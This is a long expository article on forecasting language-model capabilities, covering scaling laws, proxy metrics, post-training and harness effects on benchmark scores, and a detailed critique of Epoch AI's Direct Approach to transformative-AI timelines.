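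A regulator choosing a compute threshold above which developers must run safety tests would probably want the boundary, because weak models with the same compute don't make a strong one any safer. The boundary also suits data from many developers, since post-training can change scores a lot without changing pretraining compute. But it doesn't predict any particular model's score, it depends heavily on the few best models at each level of compute, and it may move as training methods improve.

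Some forecasts do not use compute either. In 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues used models' release dates to predict how well AI agents would do on benchmarks of long tasks. They first predicted the ratings of future leading models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then used a curve to convert those ratings into benchmark scores. Release dates are public and exact, but this approach assumes that developers will keep increasing compute and improving their methods at about the same pace, so forecasters cannot use it to predict what would happen if they stopped.

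One of their forecasts was for SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026. The best models then scored about 81%, somewhat less than the forecast for the strongest agents. This is a respectable result for a forecast made about a year ahead without any information on the models. But it is a poor test of the method near the top of the scale, because the benchmark's flawed tasks lower scores and its leaked solutions raise them. The gap between forecast and result therefore does not measure the error in predicting ability.

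### Replacing general loss with expert solutions

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, agree that general loss is a poor guide to hard reasoning tasks, but they replace it with another intermediate measure instead of dropping the step. They take a written solution to each problem, from a human expert or a strong model, and run it through the model they want to assess. The model doesn't have to solve anything. At each token, they record how well its predictions match the expert's next choice, then average over the solution:

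proxy = Σ(m × w)/Σw

Here m is a statistic for one token, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's most probable choices. The weight w makes some tokens count more, such as rare ones or those the model is uncertain about. Ten statistics and eight weightings give each model 80 proxy scores. The idea is that a model too weak to finish a proof may still rank the right next step highly when given the preceding ones, so the proxies can show progress while its benchmark score is still zero.

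The group tested this on 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. It combined the proxies into one score and used that to rank the models on benchmarks left out of the fit. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for cross-entropy loss (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation).

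That is a large difference, but these models had all been further trained for reasoning, and general loss was already known to be unreliable after such training. The families also use different tokenizers, which makes per-token averages of both loss and the proxies harder to compare. The result is therefore better evidence that the proxies can rank finished models than that loss fails within a single series of pretrained models.

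Ranking models is also easier than predicting their scores. To test forecasting itself, the group followed models during training and extrapolated accuracy from early checkpoints over an 18-fold increase in compute. The proxies improved along smooth power laws, and forecasts based on them had about half the error of those based on loss or compute. This suggests that an intermediate step can make a forecast more accurate, because a measure closer to the task can reduce the translation error by more than the extra fit adds.

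In a third test, Patel and colleagues used very small models to rank the 25 training datasets from *DataDecide*. Their rankings were as accurate as those based on the small models' benchmark scores and took roughly 10,000 times less compute.

The method needs solutions to the benchmark's problems, or to similar ones, and these may be expensive in fields where no current model is competent. The solutions can contain some mistakes, since the group kept those that ended in a wrong answer. The method also needs the assessed model's probabilities for every token, so outsiders generally can't use it to assess a closed model. The expert can be a closed model, because the method uses only its text.

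### Choosing a method

The best choice depends mainly on what the forecaster knows about the new model.

| Method | What the forecaster needs to know about the new model | What the forecast ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step, through loss | Size and data, or compute | Differences in ability between models with equal loss |
| Direct, from compute | Compute | Data, design and the ratio of tokens to parameters |
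| Direct, from size and data | Parameters and tokens | Repeated text and changes in the training mixture |
| Observational scaling law | Compute and model family | Changes of method within a family |
| Capability boundary | Compute | How close the model will come to the boundary |
| Release date and rating | Planned release date | Compute and everything else about the model |
| Expert solutions | Token probabilities from early checkpoints | Whether the model can reach a solution unaided |

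A developer can make the direct and two-step forecasts from the same small models, so trying both takes almost no extra work. If the developer keeps the same recipe and increases compute fivefold, the direct forecast is probably the better default. If few runs have finished, or the ratio of tokens to parameters is new, the two-step forecast can use more data. When the two forecasts differ by more than a few points, the developer could train one more model, between the small models and the planned one in size, and see which method predicts its score more accurately.

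## Accounting for training and computation after pretraining

Most of the forecasts described so far concern base models, which have only been pretrained. Before release, developers train these models further to follow instructions and solve problems, and users then run them in software that controls how long they work and what they can remember. These changes can greatly affect benchmark scores, but the pretraining loss stays the same because it describes the base model.

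### One model in two harnesses

The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games. The model must work out the rules and goal by playing, without instructions, and it scores higher if it uses fewer actions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game and carries out its chosen actions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The pretraining loss was the same in both tests because the model was the same, so loss explains none of the 37-point difference.

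The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work remains usable.

The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model computes before it acts.

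| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter, where Astra had almost no room to improve. More computation did not always help, since Astra did worse at low effort than with none. The value of extra reasoning depends on the harness, and vice versa, so a forecaster can't assign a fixed number of points to either.

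OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later test of Astra is consistent with this result.

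Comparing scores from different harnesses can greatly exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely quoted comparison used Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter and Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, a gap of 92 points. With both models in the Standard harness, the gap was 55 points.

### Instruction tuning

In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good responses. A base model may have learned the answer to an exam question but follow the question with another one, as an exam paper would, so an automatic checker marks it wrong. Tuning can fix this without teaching the model anything about the subject.

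The gain from further training depends on the benchmark. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* found that base models scored close to the best further-trained models with the same pretraining compute on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below them on difficult mathematics and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Some of the further-trained models had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so instruction tuning doesn't account for the whole gap.

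Further training can also lower scores. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 40,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems, written by a larger Qwen model. One, a smaller Qwen model, got worse on many tests outside mathematics but better on some tests of knowledge and planning. The other, from Google's Gemma family, got worse on everything outside mathematics. A correction measured on one base model may therefore have the wrong sign for another.

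### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a checker rewards the successful attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Developers have used this method heavily since 2024 to train models that reason at length before answering.

This probably explains why GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding, even though Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run probably took less compute. It also estimates that reasoning training can match a given level of performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, though Epoch AI calls this a rough figure, based on limited data and dependent on the benchmark. Under the refitted scaling law, a tenfold increase in compute at Chinchilla's scale lowers loss by about 0.05 nats. A forecaster who left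 out reasoning training could therefore predict the loss perfectly and still rank the two models in the wrong order.

The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, extrapolated benchmark scores from Meta's Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend for its pretraining compute. This check is rough because it applies one developer's trend to another developer's model. But it suggests that the trend had not broken down, and that GPT-5 improved because of something the trend left out.

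The size of the omitted effect is also changing. Epoch AI reports that most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything afterwards. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3. A correction estimated on one generation of models may therefore be too small for the next.

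### Forecasting a reinforcement-learning run

Khatri and colleagues describe progress during reinforcement learning with an S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. R₀ is the starting score, A is the maximum score, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model has a starting score of 20% and a maximum score of 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour), and B is 1. The model scores 40.0% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 46.7% after 20,000, 52.0% after 40,000 and 55.6% after 80,000.

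The group fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the curve closely predicted the scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Three smaller-scale repeat runs of the same method gave an error margin of ±2 points on the ceiling.

These are forecasts of a run already under way. They can help a developer decide whether to continue, but until further training has started, they can't be used to predict what score a base model will reach. The ceiling also depends on the training method. With the same base model, using higher numerical precision in the network's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The group also fitted its curves to scores on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, which should be easier to predict than scores on an unrelated benchmark.

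Cheng and colleagues fitted both the S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to two training runs, one on mathematics alone and the other on mathematics and code. They then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute to test the forecasts. Both formulas fitted the early scores almost perfectly. Later, the mathematics run stayed closer to the line, while the mixed run levelled off and scored lower than the line predicted. The forecasts were reliable on mathematics tests but much less reliable on coding and planning.

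Extrapolating from early scores has the same problem here as it does with curves from loss to accuracy. In the invented example, a line through the scores at 10,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours predicts 60.0% at 80,000 GPU-hours, which is over 4 points too high, and a forecaster could not detect the error from those two scores.

### From pretraining loss to the final score

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested whether pretraining loss predicts the score after reinforcement learning. They used chess because small models can learn it and a chess engine can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. For the reinforcement-learning comparisons, they took models of four sizes at several stages of pretraining, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and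 trained them on puzzles. Their formula is

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N is model size, D is the number of pretraining tokens and C is reinforcement-learning compute. The function f gives the score when C equals a reference amount, C_ref, and g gives the gain from each further tenfold increase in C.

Models with lower pretraining loss almost always had higher final scores. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 with little reinforcement learning and 0.99 with the most. Loss correlated less strongly with scores measured just before reinforcement learning began, possibly because reinforcement learning removes superficial differences in how models answer, making their scores depend more on what they learned in pretraining.

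Loss alone was not enough, though, because models pretrained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in compute. If two models have the same loss and both score 40% at the reference compute, but one gains 5 points per tenfold increase and the other gains 8, then at a hundredth of the reference compute the first scores 30% and the second 24%.

This is the best evidence so far that pretraining loss can still predict benchmark performance after reinforcement learning, but it comes from favourable conditions. All the pretraining data was chess, so the loss was much closer to a task loss than to loss on general text, and every model received the same later training. A high rank correlation over a wide range of losses also allows exceptions among models with similar losses, like those that differed in weight decay.

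Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics with 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model. Because the checkpoints came from a single main run, loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of more tokens.

### Repeated sampling

A user can also use more computation by asking for many answers and keeping one that passes a check. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If attempts are independent and p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, pass@N is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over all problems.

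Two models with the same average pass rate can solve different shares of problems when given several attempts. Suppose one model always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the others, while a second has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 30%. With 16 attempts per problem, the first still solves 30%, while the second solves about 99.7%.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show mathematically why loss can be a poor guide here. Loss is an average over all the text, but success in N attempts depends on how often the model makes a good answer extremely unlikely. They measure this with a coverage profile, the share of answers in the training distribution to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability. A lower share is better, and it satisfies

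coverage profile ≤ K/ln(N/e)

where K is the model's excess loss over the true distribution, added up over a whole answer. Suppose the excess is only 0.01 nats per token and answers have 1,000 tokens, so that K is 10. The formula then guarantees a share of 10% or less only when N reaches about 10⁴⁴. Real models need far fewer attempts, so the guarantee is useless for forecasting. In the group's experiments on a graph puzzle, the excess loss kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage was the better predictor of success when N was large. Nobody can measure coverage exactly on ordinary text, however, because the true distribution is unknown.

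Reinforcement learning can move the score for one attempt (pass@1) and the score for N attempts (pass@N) in opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues found that it most often raised the score for one attempt but lowered the score for 1,024 attempts below the base model's, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, training the Qwen model on mathematics raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning barely changed pass@16 for the larger models, and more pretraining often helped more. Forecasters therefore have to state the number of attempts, and they can't use a curve fitted to single attempts to predict the score for a thousand.

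### Whether the base model sets the limit

Some researchers argue that pretraining still determines what a model can do. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strong claim that no later training can bring out an ability the model never acquired in pretraining. If so, a forecaster could use the base model to predict an upper limit on performance, even without knowing how close later training would come to it.

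Good evidence supports a weaker version of this view. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning added missing skills only when it lasted about as long as pretraining. Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning gave poorly pretrained models limited gains. In Khatri's experiments, a larger model had a much higher performance ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter one and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

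The strong version is difficult to test because a language model gives some probability to every possible answer, so its defenders can always say that the ability was already there. On hard chess puzzles, reinforcement learning raised some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, though it also reinforced wrong ones. After Cheng's group trained the Qwen model on mathematics, 12.7% of its answers used an approach that did not appear in 16 answers from the base model to the same question. Neither result shows that training created a new ability, because the correct chess moves already had some probability and 16 answers are too few to show that the base model never uses an approach.

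Forecasters need to know the score at a realistic budget, where the method clearly matters. The change in numerical precision raised the ceiling by 9 points with the same base model. The base model constrains the final score, but forecasters cannot infer from its loss how much of the remaining possible improvement a developer will achieve.

### Including these stages in a forecast

A developer that has settled on its post-training process can treat the effect of that process as a separate term, as Shen's formula does. It would put several small base models with different losses through the whole process, then fit the gain as a function of loss and reinforcement-learning compute. The gain can't be the same number of points for every forecast, because a model that already scores 90% can't gain 20 points. The developer also needs a separate estimate for each benchmark, with the harness and reasoning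 effort held fixed, because the same training can help on one benchmark and hurt on another.

Outsiders seldom know enough to do this and should give a range instead. The low end can be the forecast for the base model, and the high end can come from the best released models with similar pretraining compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* found that such upper boundaries were fairly stable over time on four of six benchmarks but kept rising in mathematics, so forecasters should set the high end higher on reasoning tests. They must still specify a harness. For Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a range covering every setting ARC Prize tried would run from 17.5% to 99.9%.

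Forecasting only base models is the best way to test the translation from loss to score, because it excludes the later stages. It may also be good enough for knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro, where later training adds little. For reasoning tests, it will probably underestimate the released system's score by a wide margin. A forecaster who used it in early 2025 could have predicted GPT-4.5's scores correctly and still not have anticipated GPT-5's later that year.

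## Estimating human-level performance from loss

The Direct Approach does not use benchmarks, because nobody knows what benchmark score a model would need before it could do a scientist's job. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed using a model's loss to estimate how much of its writing an expert would have to read before recognizing that a machine wrote it. If the expert could read a whole scientific paper and still be unsure, they argue, the model must be at least as competent as the people who write such papers. Epoch AI, where both worked, used the method to forecast when AI would become transformative, meaning it would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

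### From reducible loss to a length of text

A model's cross-entropy loss on human text has two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here p is the true probability distribution of human text, and q is the model's. H(p) is the entropy of the text, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q), is the extra loss caused by q differing from p. If the irreducible loss in the scaling law, E, equals H(p), then the reducible loss is the divergence per token between human text and the model.

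The divergence also determines how quickly a judge can tell the two apart. Imagine an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities and reads a text that is equally likely to come from a person or the model. At each token, the judge divides the human probability by the model's and adds the logarithm to a running total. If a word has a probability of 0.06 in human writing and 0.05 under the model, it adds ln 1.2, or 0.18 nats, in favour of a human author. Other words count against one. When the author is human, the average gain per token is exactly D(p‖q). To reach odds of 9 to 1, or 90% confidence, the total has to reach ln 9, which is about 2.2 nats. The number of tokens the judge needs, k, is therefore

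k ≈ ln(odds) / reducible loss

Barnett and Besiroglu call this the model's k-performance. The simple formula slightly overestimates it. A judge who stops at 90% confidence is wrong a tenth of the time, so the total in favour of the true author averages only 0.8 × ln 9. Their full formula corrects for this, which reduces the estimated length of text by a fifth.

Both formulas assume that the statistics of language stay the same over time and that a long enough sample would reveal them in full. They also depend on whether a human or the model wrote the text. When the judge reads the model's output, the average evidence per token is D(q‖p), which the loss does not measure and which can be much larger than D(p‖q).

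### The calculation for Chinchilla

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.247 nats. An ideal judge would need 2.2/0.247, or about 9 tokens, which is six or seven English words. The refitted constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give 0.157 nats and 14 tokens. The middle column below uses more precise values for the original constants, which Besiroglu's group found in comments in the original paper's source files.

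| | Original, as printed | Original, unrounded | Refitted (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss (nats) | 0.247 | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Tokens an ideal judge needs | 9 | 10 | 14 |
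| Compute for 10,000 tokens (FLOP) | 4 × 10⁴³ | 2 × 10⁴³ | 6 × 10³⁹ |

The last row gives the compute needed to fool an ideal judge for 10,000 tokens. The reducible loss would have to fall to 2.2/10,000, or 0.00022 nats. Compute is lowest when α times the size term equals β times the data term. With the printed constants, the size term is then 0.00010 and the data term 0.00012. Solving for N and D gives 2.8 × 10¹⁹ parameters and 2.1 × 10²³ tokens, and 6ND is 3.6 × 10⁴³ FLOP. The refitted constants give 1.2 × 10¹⁹ parameters, 8.5 × 10¹⁹ tokens and 5.9 × 10³⁹ FLOP.

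The two answers differ by a factor of about 6,000. Most of the gap comes from the amount of data, because the refitted β is much higher. Cutting the reducible loss to a tenth takes about 3 million times as much compute with the printed constants and about 400,000 times as much with the refitted ones, and this difference grows with every further cut.

Besiroglu's group left five runs out of its fit because they used very little training text for their model size. Including them changes the fitted constants and lowers the requirement by roughly another hundredfold. The group had good reason to exclude such inefficient runs, but a forecast that depends this much on five runs out of 245 is fragile. The forecast also extends the scaling law at least 16 orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla's compute. Li and Maddison found that the same formula's predictions got worse quickly starting at about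 100 times the compute of the largest run used to fit it.

### Human judges

No human reader could identify Chinchilla's writing from seven words. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore assume that people draw the same conclusions as an ideal judge, but more slowly by a constant factor:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(Bayes factor)/slowdown

The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence in the text. A judge with a slowdown of 50 needs 50 times as much text as an ideal judge. A judge who notices only 2% of the clues, but weighs those correctly, would also need 50 times as much on average.

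A higher slowdown means that people are easier to fool, so a model needs less compute to fool them. The table shows the compute a model would need to fool a human judge for 10,000 tokens.

| Slowdown | Tokens for an ideal judge | Original constants, as printed (FLOP) | Refitted constants (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 4 × 10⁴³ | 6 × 10³⁹ |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 × 10³⁷ | 1 × 10³⁴ |
| 50 | 200 | 3 × 10³² | 2 × 10³⁰ |
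| 250 | 40 | 9 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch polled its staff for estimates of the slowdown because nobody had measured it. The resulting distribution had a median of 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of about 290. Moving from the 15th to the 85th percentile changes the required compute by eight to ten orders of magnitude, far more than the choice of constants does.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to narrow the range. Volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and signal when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. Researchers would reward them for speed and for being right about 90% of the time, then compare their speed with an ideal judge's. However, the ideal judge's speed depends on the true entropy of human text, which nobody knows. Asking volunteers to tell two models apart would avoid this problem, because researchers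 can compute both models' probabilities exactly, but people may be better or worse at that than at telling a model from a person.

Even one rough measurement would help a lot. If readers needed about 450 tokens, the length of a short blog post, to recognize Chinchilla's writing, the slowdown would be about 50 with the printed constants and about 32 with the refitted ones. Fooling the same readers for 10,000 tokens would then take 3 × 10³² FLOP in the first case and 2 × 10³¹ in the second. The gap between the two sets of constants shrinks to a factor of 14 because both sets must now match the same observation.

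### The length of the task

The forecaster also has to decide how long the model must remain indistinguishable. Barnett and Besiroglu illustrate the choice with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a model's play from another grandmaster's, the model will pass in almost any single game, because nearly all games are shorter than that.

Epoch AI chose scientific papers as its test of transformative AI, reasoning that a model whose papers were indistinguishable from real ones would probably be transformative. It estimated that the average paper has 8.4 pages of 500 words, or about 5,600 tokens. Its staff's estimates of the required length had an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens and a midpoint of about 21,000, the length of nearly four average papers.

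Barnett and Besiroglu consider this length an even larger source of uncertainty than the scaling law, since forecasters can estimate it only by intuition for many tasks. Their 2023 report suggests testing the method on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go by comparing the predicted compute with the compute used to reach human level, but it does not include such a test.

### From a compute requirement to a date

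Epoch AI's interactive model repeatedly drew random values for the scaling law, the slowdown and the task length, and calculated the compute requirement for each draw. It then lowered the probability of requirements near or below 10²⁵ FLOP, because a model already trained with about that much compute had not transformed the world.

To turn the requirement into a date, the model projected how much money a developer would spend on one training run, how much compute a dollar would buy, and how much more effective algorithmic progress would make that compute. Suppose that each year spending triples, a dollar buys 30% more compute, and better algorithms make compute 2.5 times as effective. Effective compute then grows almost tenfold a year, so going from 10²⁵ to 10³¹ FLOP takes about six years.

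Spending cannot triple indefinitely, so Epoch capped it at a share of world output, with an 80% interval from 0.0137% to 1.46%. Spending that started at $61 million in 2023 and tripled every year would reach the middle of that range, about $165 billion, in roughly seven years. If a simulated requirement has not been met by then, it may not be met for decades. This helps explain why the model's latest published output has a median of 2029 but a 90th percentile of 2084.

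### Whether indistinguishable means competent

The argument for this assumption is that any weakness in the model's work would give the judge evidence. That is hard to dispute for an ideal judge but much less convincing for a human one, since the slowdown exists only because people miss evidence. With a slowdown of 50, an ideal judge would need only 200 tokens to recognize a model that fools an expert for 10,000. The expert could be missing harmless quirks of style or the fact that the measurements in the paper are invented.

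Barnett and Besiroglu let the forecaster choose how strong the judge is, and the judge may have special tools or unlimited time. This answers the objection in principle, but a stronger judge has a lower slowdown. Replacing a judge whose slowdown is 50 with an ideal judge raises the required compute by nine to eleven orders of magnitude.

Critics also pointed out that scientists have to run experiments and observe the world, not just write papers. Barnett agreed. He was mainly trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long texts, and he considered it a separate and questionable assumption that transformative AI would follow.

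An important paper also differs from the papers before it, so a model might imitate the existing literature very well without ever discovering anything. Barnett replied that language models could already write text that was not in their training data, such as new poems. New poems are only weak evidence that a model could make discoveries, which have to be true as well as new.

### Whether the loss floor is the entropy of human text

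Critics objected that E may not equal the entropy of natural text, because it is only the loss that one kind of network, trained in one way on one collection of text, would approach as its size and training data grew without limit. Barnett accepted this for the published law, since a network that can see only a limited amount of earlier text can't use everything that would help it predict. But he argued that E would still approach the true entropy for a sufficiently flexible class of models.

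If E is above the true entropy, the gap remains part of the divergence however much compute the developer uses. A gap of 0.01 nats would let an ideal judge recognize even an infinitely large model after about 220 tokens. The 10,000-token calculation holds only if the gap is well below 0.00022 nats. The standard error on the refitted E is 0.03 nats, more than 100 times as large, and the two published values of E differ by 0.12 nats.

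In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere calls E a dangling parameter because researchers can estimate it only by fitting the law's other constants at the same time. Lourie and colleagues found that fits to small models also give unstable values of E.

There may not even be a single entropy. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines entropy relative to an observer with limited computation. The digits from a random-number program, for example, look like noise to a reader who cannot work out the program, but are fully predictable to one who can. Some of what a fitted law treats as irreducible may similarly be predictable with more computation. An ideal judge with unlimited computation could use those patterns to recognize the model, while a human expert probably could not. This makes the objection less serious for human judges, but gives another reason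 to doubt that their slowdown is constant.

Scientific papers may also have a different scaling law from the text that Hoffmann's group used. The group's training mixture was 45% general web pages and 30% books, and the rest was news, source code, Wikipedia and C4. Brandfonbrener and colleagues stress that a scaling law applies only to the data distribution it was fitted to. Hoffmann's group found that the best split of compute between model size and data was similar for C4 and code, but this does not determine how much compute a model needs to reach a given reducible loss on scientific papers. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge the limitation, and Barnett said he would have used a law for scientific text if one had existed.

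### Rare but decisive errors

A model can have a very low average loss and still make errors that show it isn't human. Suppose a model imitates human writing perfectly, except that it writes a nonsense word no person would use once every 1,000 tokens on average. Its probabilities for the words people do use are 0.1% too low, so its reducible loss is only 0.001 nats. The formula implies that an ideal judge would need 2,200 tokens to tell the model from a human, and a person with a slowdown of 50 would need 110,000 tokens, or about 20 papers.

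The judge would recognize the model at the first nonsense word, which would appear after about 1,000 tokens on average. More than 99% of the model's papers would contain at least one. These words barely affect the loss because it is measured on human text, where they never appear, while the judge reads text the model wrote.

Sempere raised this possibility when he questioned the assumption that a judge's confidence is close to the threshold when the judge stops. An occasional clear giveaway, such as a badly drawn hand in a computer-generated picture, can take the judge from unsure to certain at once. He did not expect this to cause much error, but the nonsense-word example suggests that it could.

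A slowdown measured on today's models would reflect their mix of subtle and obvious errors, and it would apply to later models if that mix stays the same. But if training removes the subtle errors first, obvious errors will account for more of the remaining loss, and the measured slowdown will be too high for later models. Barnett and Besiroglu's proposed experiment would test for this, since they designed it partly to check whether the slowdown is constant across different texts.

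Sempere's other criticism was that judges who knew they were slow could correct for it. He thought it more likely that people misread some evidence as pointing the wrong way. A judge who misreads 49% of clues makes only a fiftieth of an ideal judge's average progress, which looks like a 50-fold slowdown. But that judge would often feel 90% sure after a short text and be right only about half the time, whereas the slowdown model assumes the judge keeps reading and is right 90% of the time. Rewarding volunteers for accurate confidence would help researchers distinguish misreading from slowness.

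### Why the result is meant as an upper bound

A model can be competent without resembling a person. The best chess and Go programs play far better than any human, and an expert can easily tell their moves from a human's. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore present the compute requirement as an upper bound, because developers may find a way to reach the same ability with less compute than near-perfect imitation would take. Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate, since it rewards a model for solving a problem whether or not it does so as a person would.

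Epoch AI calls the bound soft, so it moves every requirement closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, keeping five sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude. For example, a requirement of 10³⁹ FLOP becomes 10³⁵ FLOP. The fraction, the slowdown and the task length are all judgements.

Sempere describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on the scaling law continuing to hold and the simplifications not introducing too much error. If E is above the true entropy, or if rare errors persist as loss falls, imitating human scientists could take more compute than the method predicts, or be impossible with any amount. Transformative AI might still arrive sooner by another route, but this calculation would no longer be a reason to expect that.

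### What the interactive model gave

The table gives the model's published forecasts and two results from a separate Python notebook that Epoch also released. The 2023 row comes from *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The next row and the two notebook results come from Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024).

| Version | Median year | Probability by 2050 | Probability by 2100 |
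|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive model, May 2023 | 2036 | 70% | – |
| Interactive model, as reported in May 2024 | 2033 | – | 79% |
| Interactive model, latest published output | 2029 | 85% | 91% |
| Notebook, original constants | 2054 | 43% | 83% |
| Notebook, refitted constants | 2044 | 62% | 89% |

The rows are not fully comparable. Until January 2024, Epoch assumed in its figures that transformative AI would arrive by 2100, and the notebook uses different assumptions from the interactive model. Within the notebook, though, changing only the scaling-law constants made the median date ten years earlier and lowered the median compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP.

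Convergence Analysis also varied the interactive model's two human inputs, the slowdown and the length of the required text. The median started at 2033. Narrowing the slowdown to between 5 and 100 moved the median to 2039, and narrowing the slowdown to between 2 and 5 moved it to 2076. Making the required text ten times as long moved the median to 2057. Changes in the other direction had little effect, because the model already included the assumption that transformative AI had not yet arrived.

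The forecast also depends on the model's inputs on economic and technical trends. In October 2023, Epoch raised its estimate of spending growth from 34–91% a year to 146–246%. Faster spending growth makes the forecast date earlier, even without new evidence about what an AI model with a given loss can do.

Forecasters who supplied some of the model's inputs gave much lower probabilities of transformative AI than the model did. The XPT post took predictions from a forecasting tournament that closed in October 2022 and put them into the model. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their own estimate was 3.75%. With the experts' inputs, it gave 65%, but their own estimate was 16%. The remaining inputs were Epoch's, so the forecasters may have disagreed with those inputs, with the method, or with both.

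### Whether Epoch still relies on it

Epoch never presented the model's output as its considered view. When Barnett introduced the method, he thought it would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, but he hoped it would still be a better foundation than existing models, such as those that estimate compute requirements by comparing AI with the human brain.

Epoch switched off the model's interactive features in March 2024, and its log lists no changes since then. Convergence Analysis reported in May 2024 that Epoch intended to switch to the refitted constants, but the page still gives the original ones. The page also prints A as 306 instead of 406.4. This is probably a typo, and if the model had used 306, the compute requirement would only have fallen by about half.

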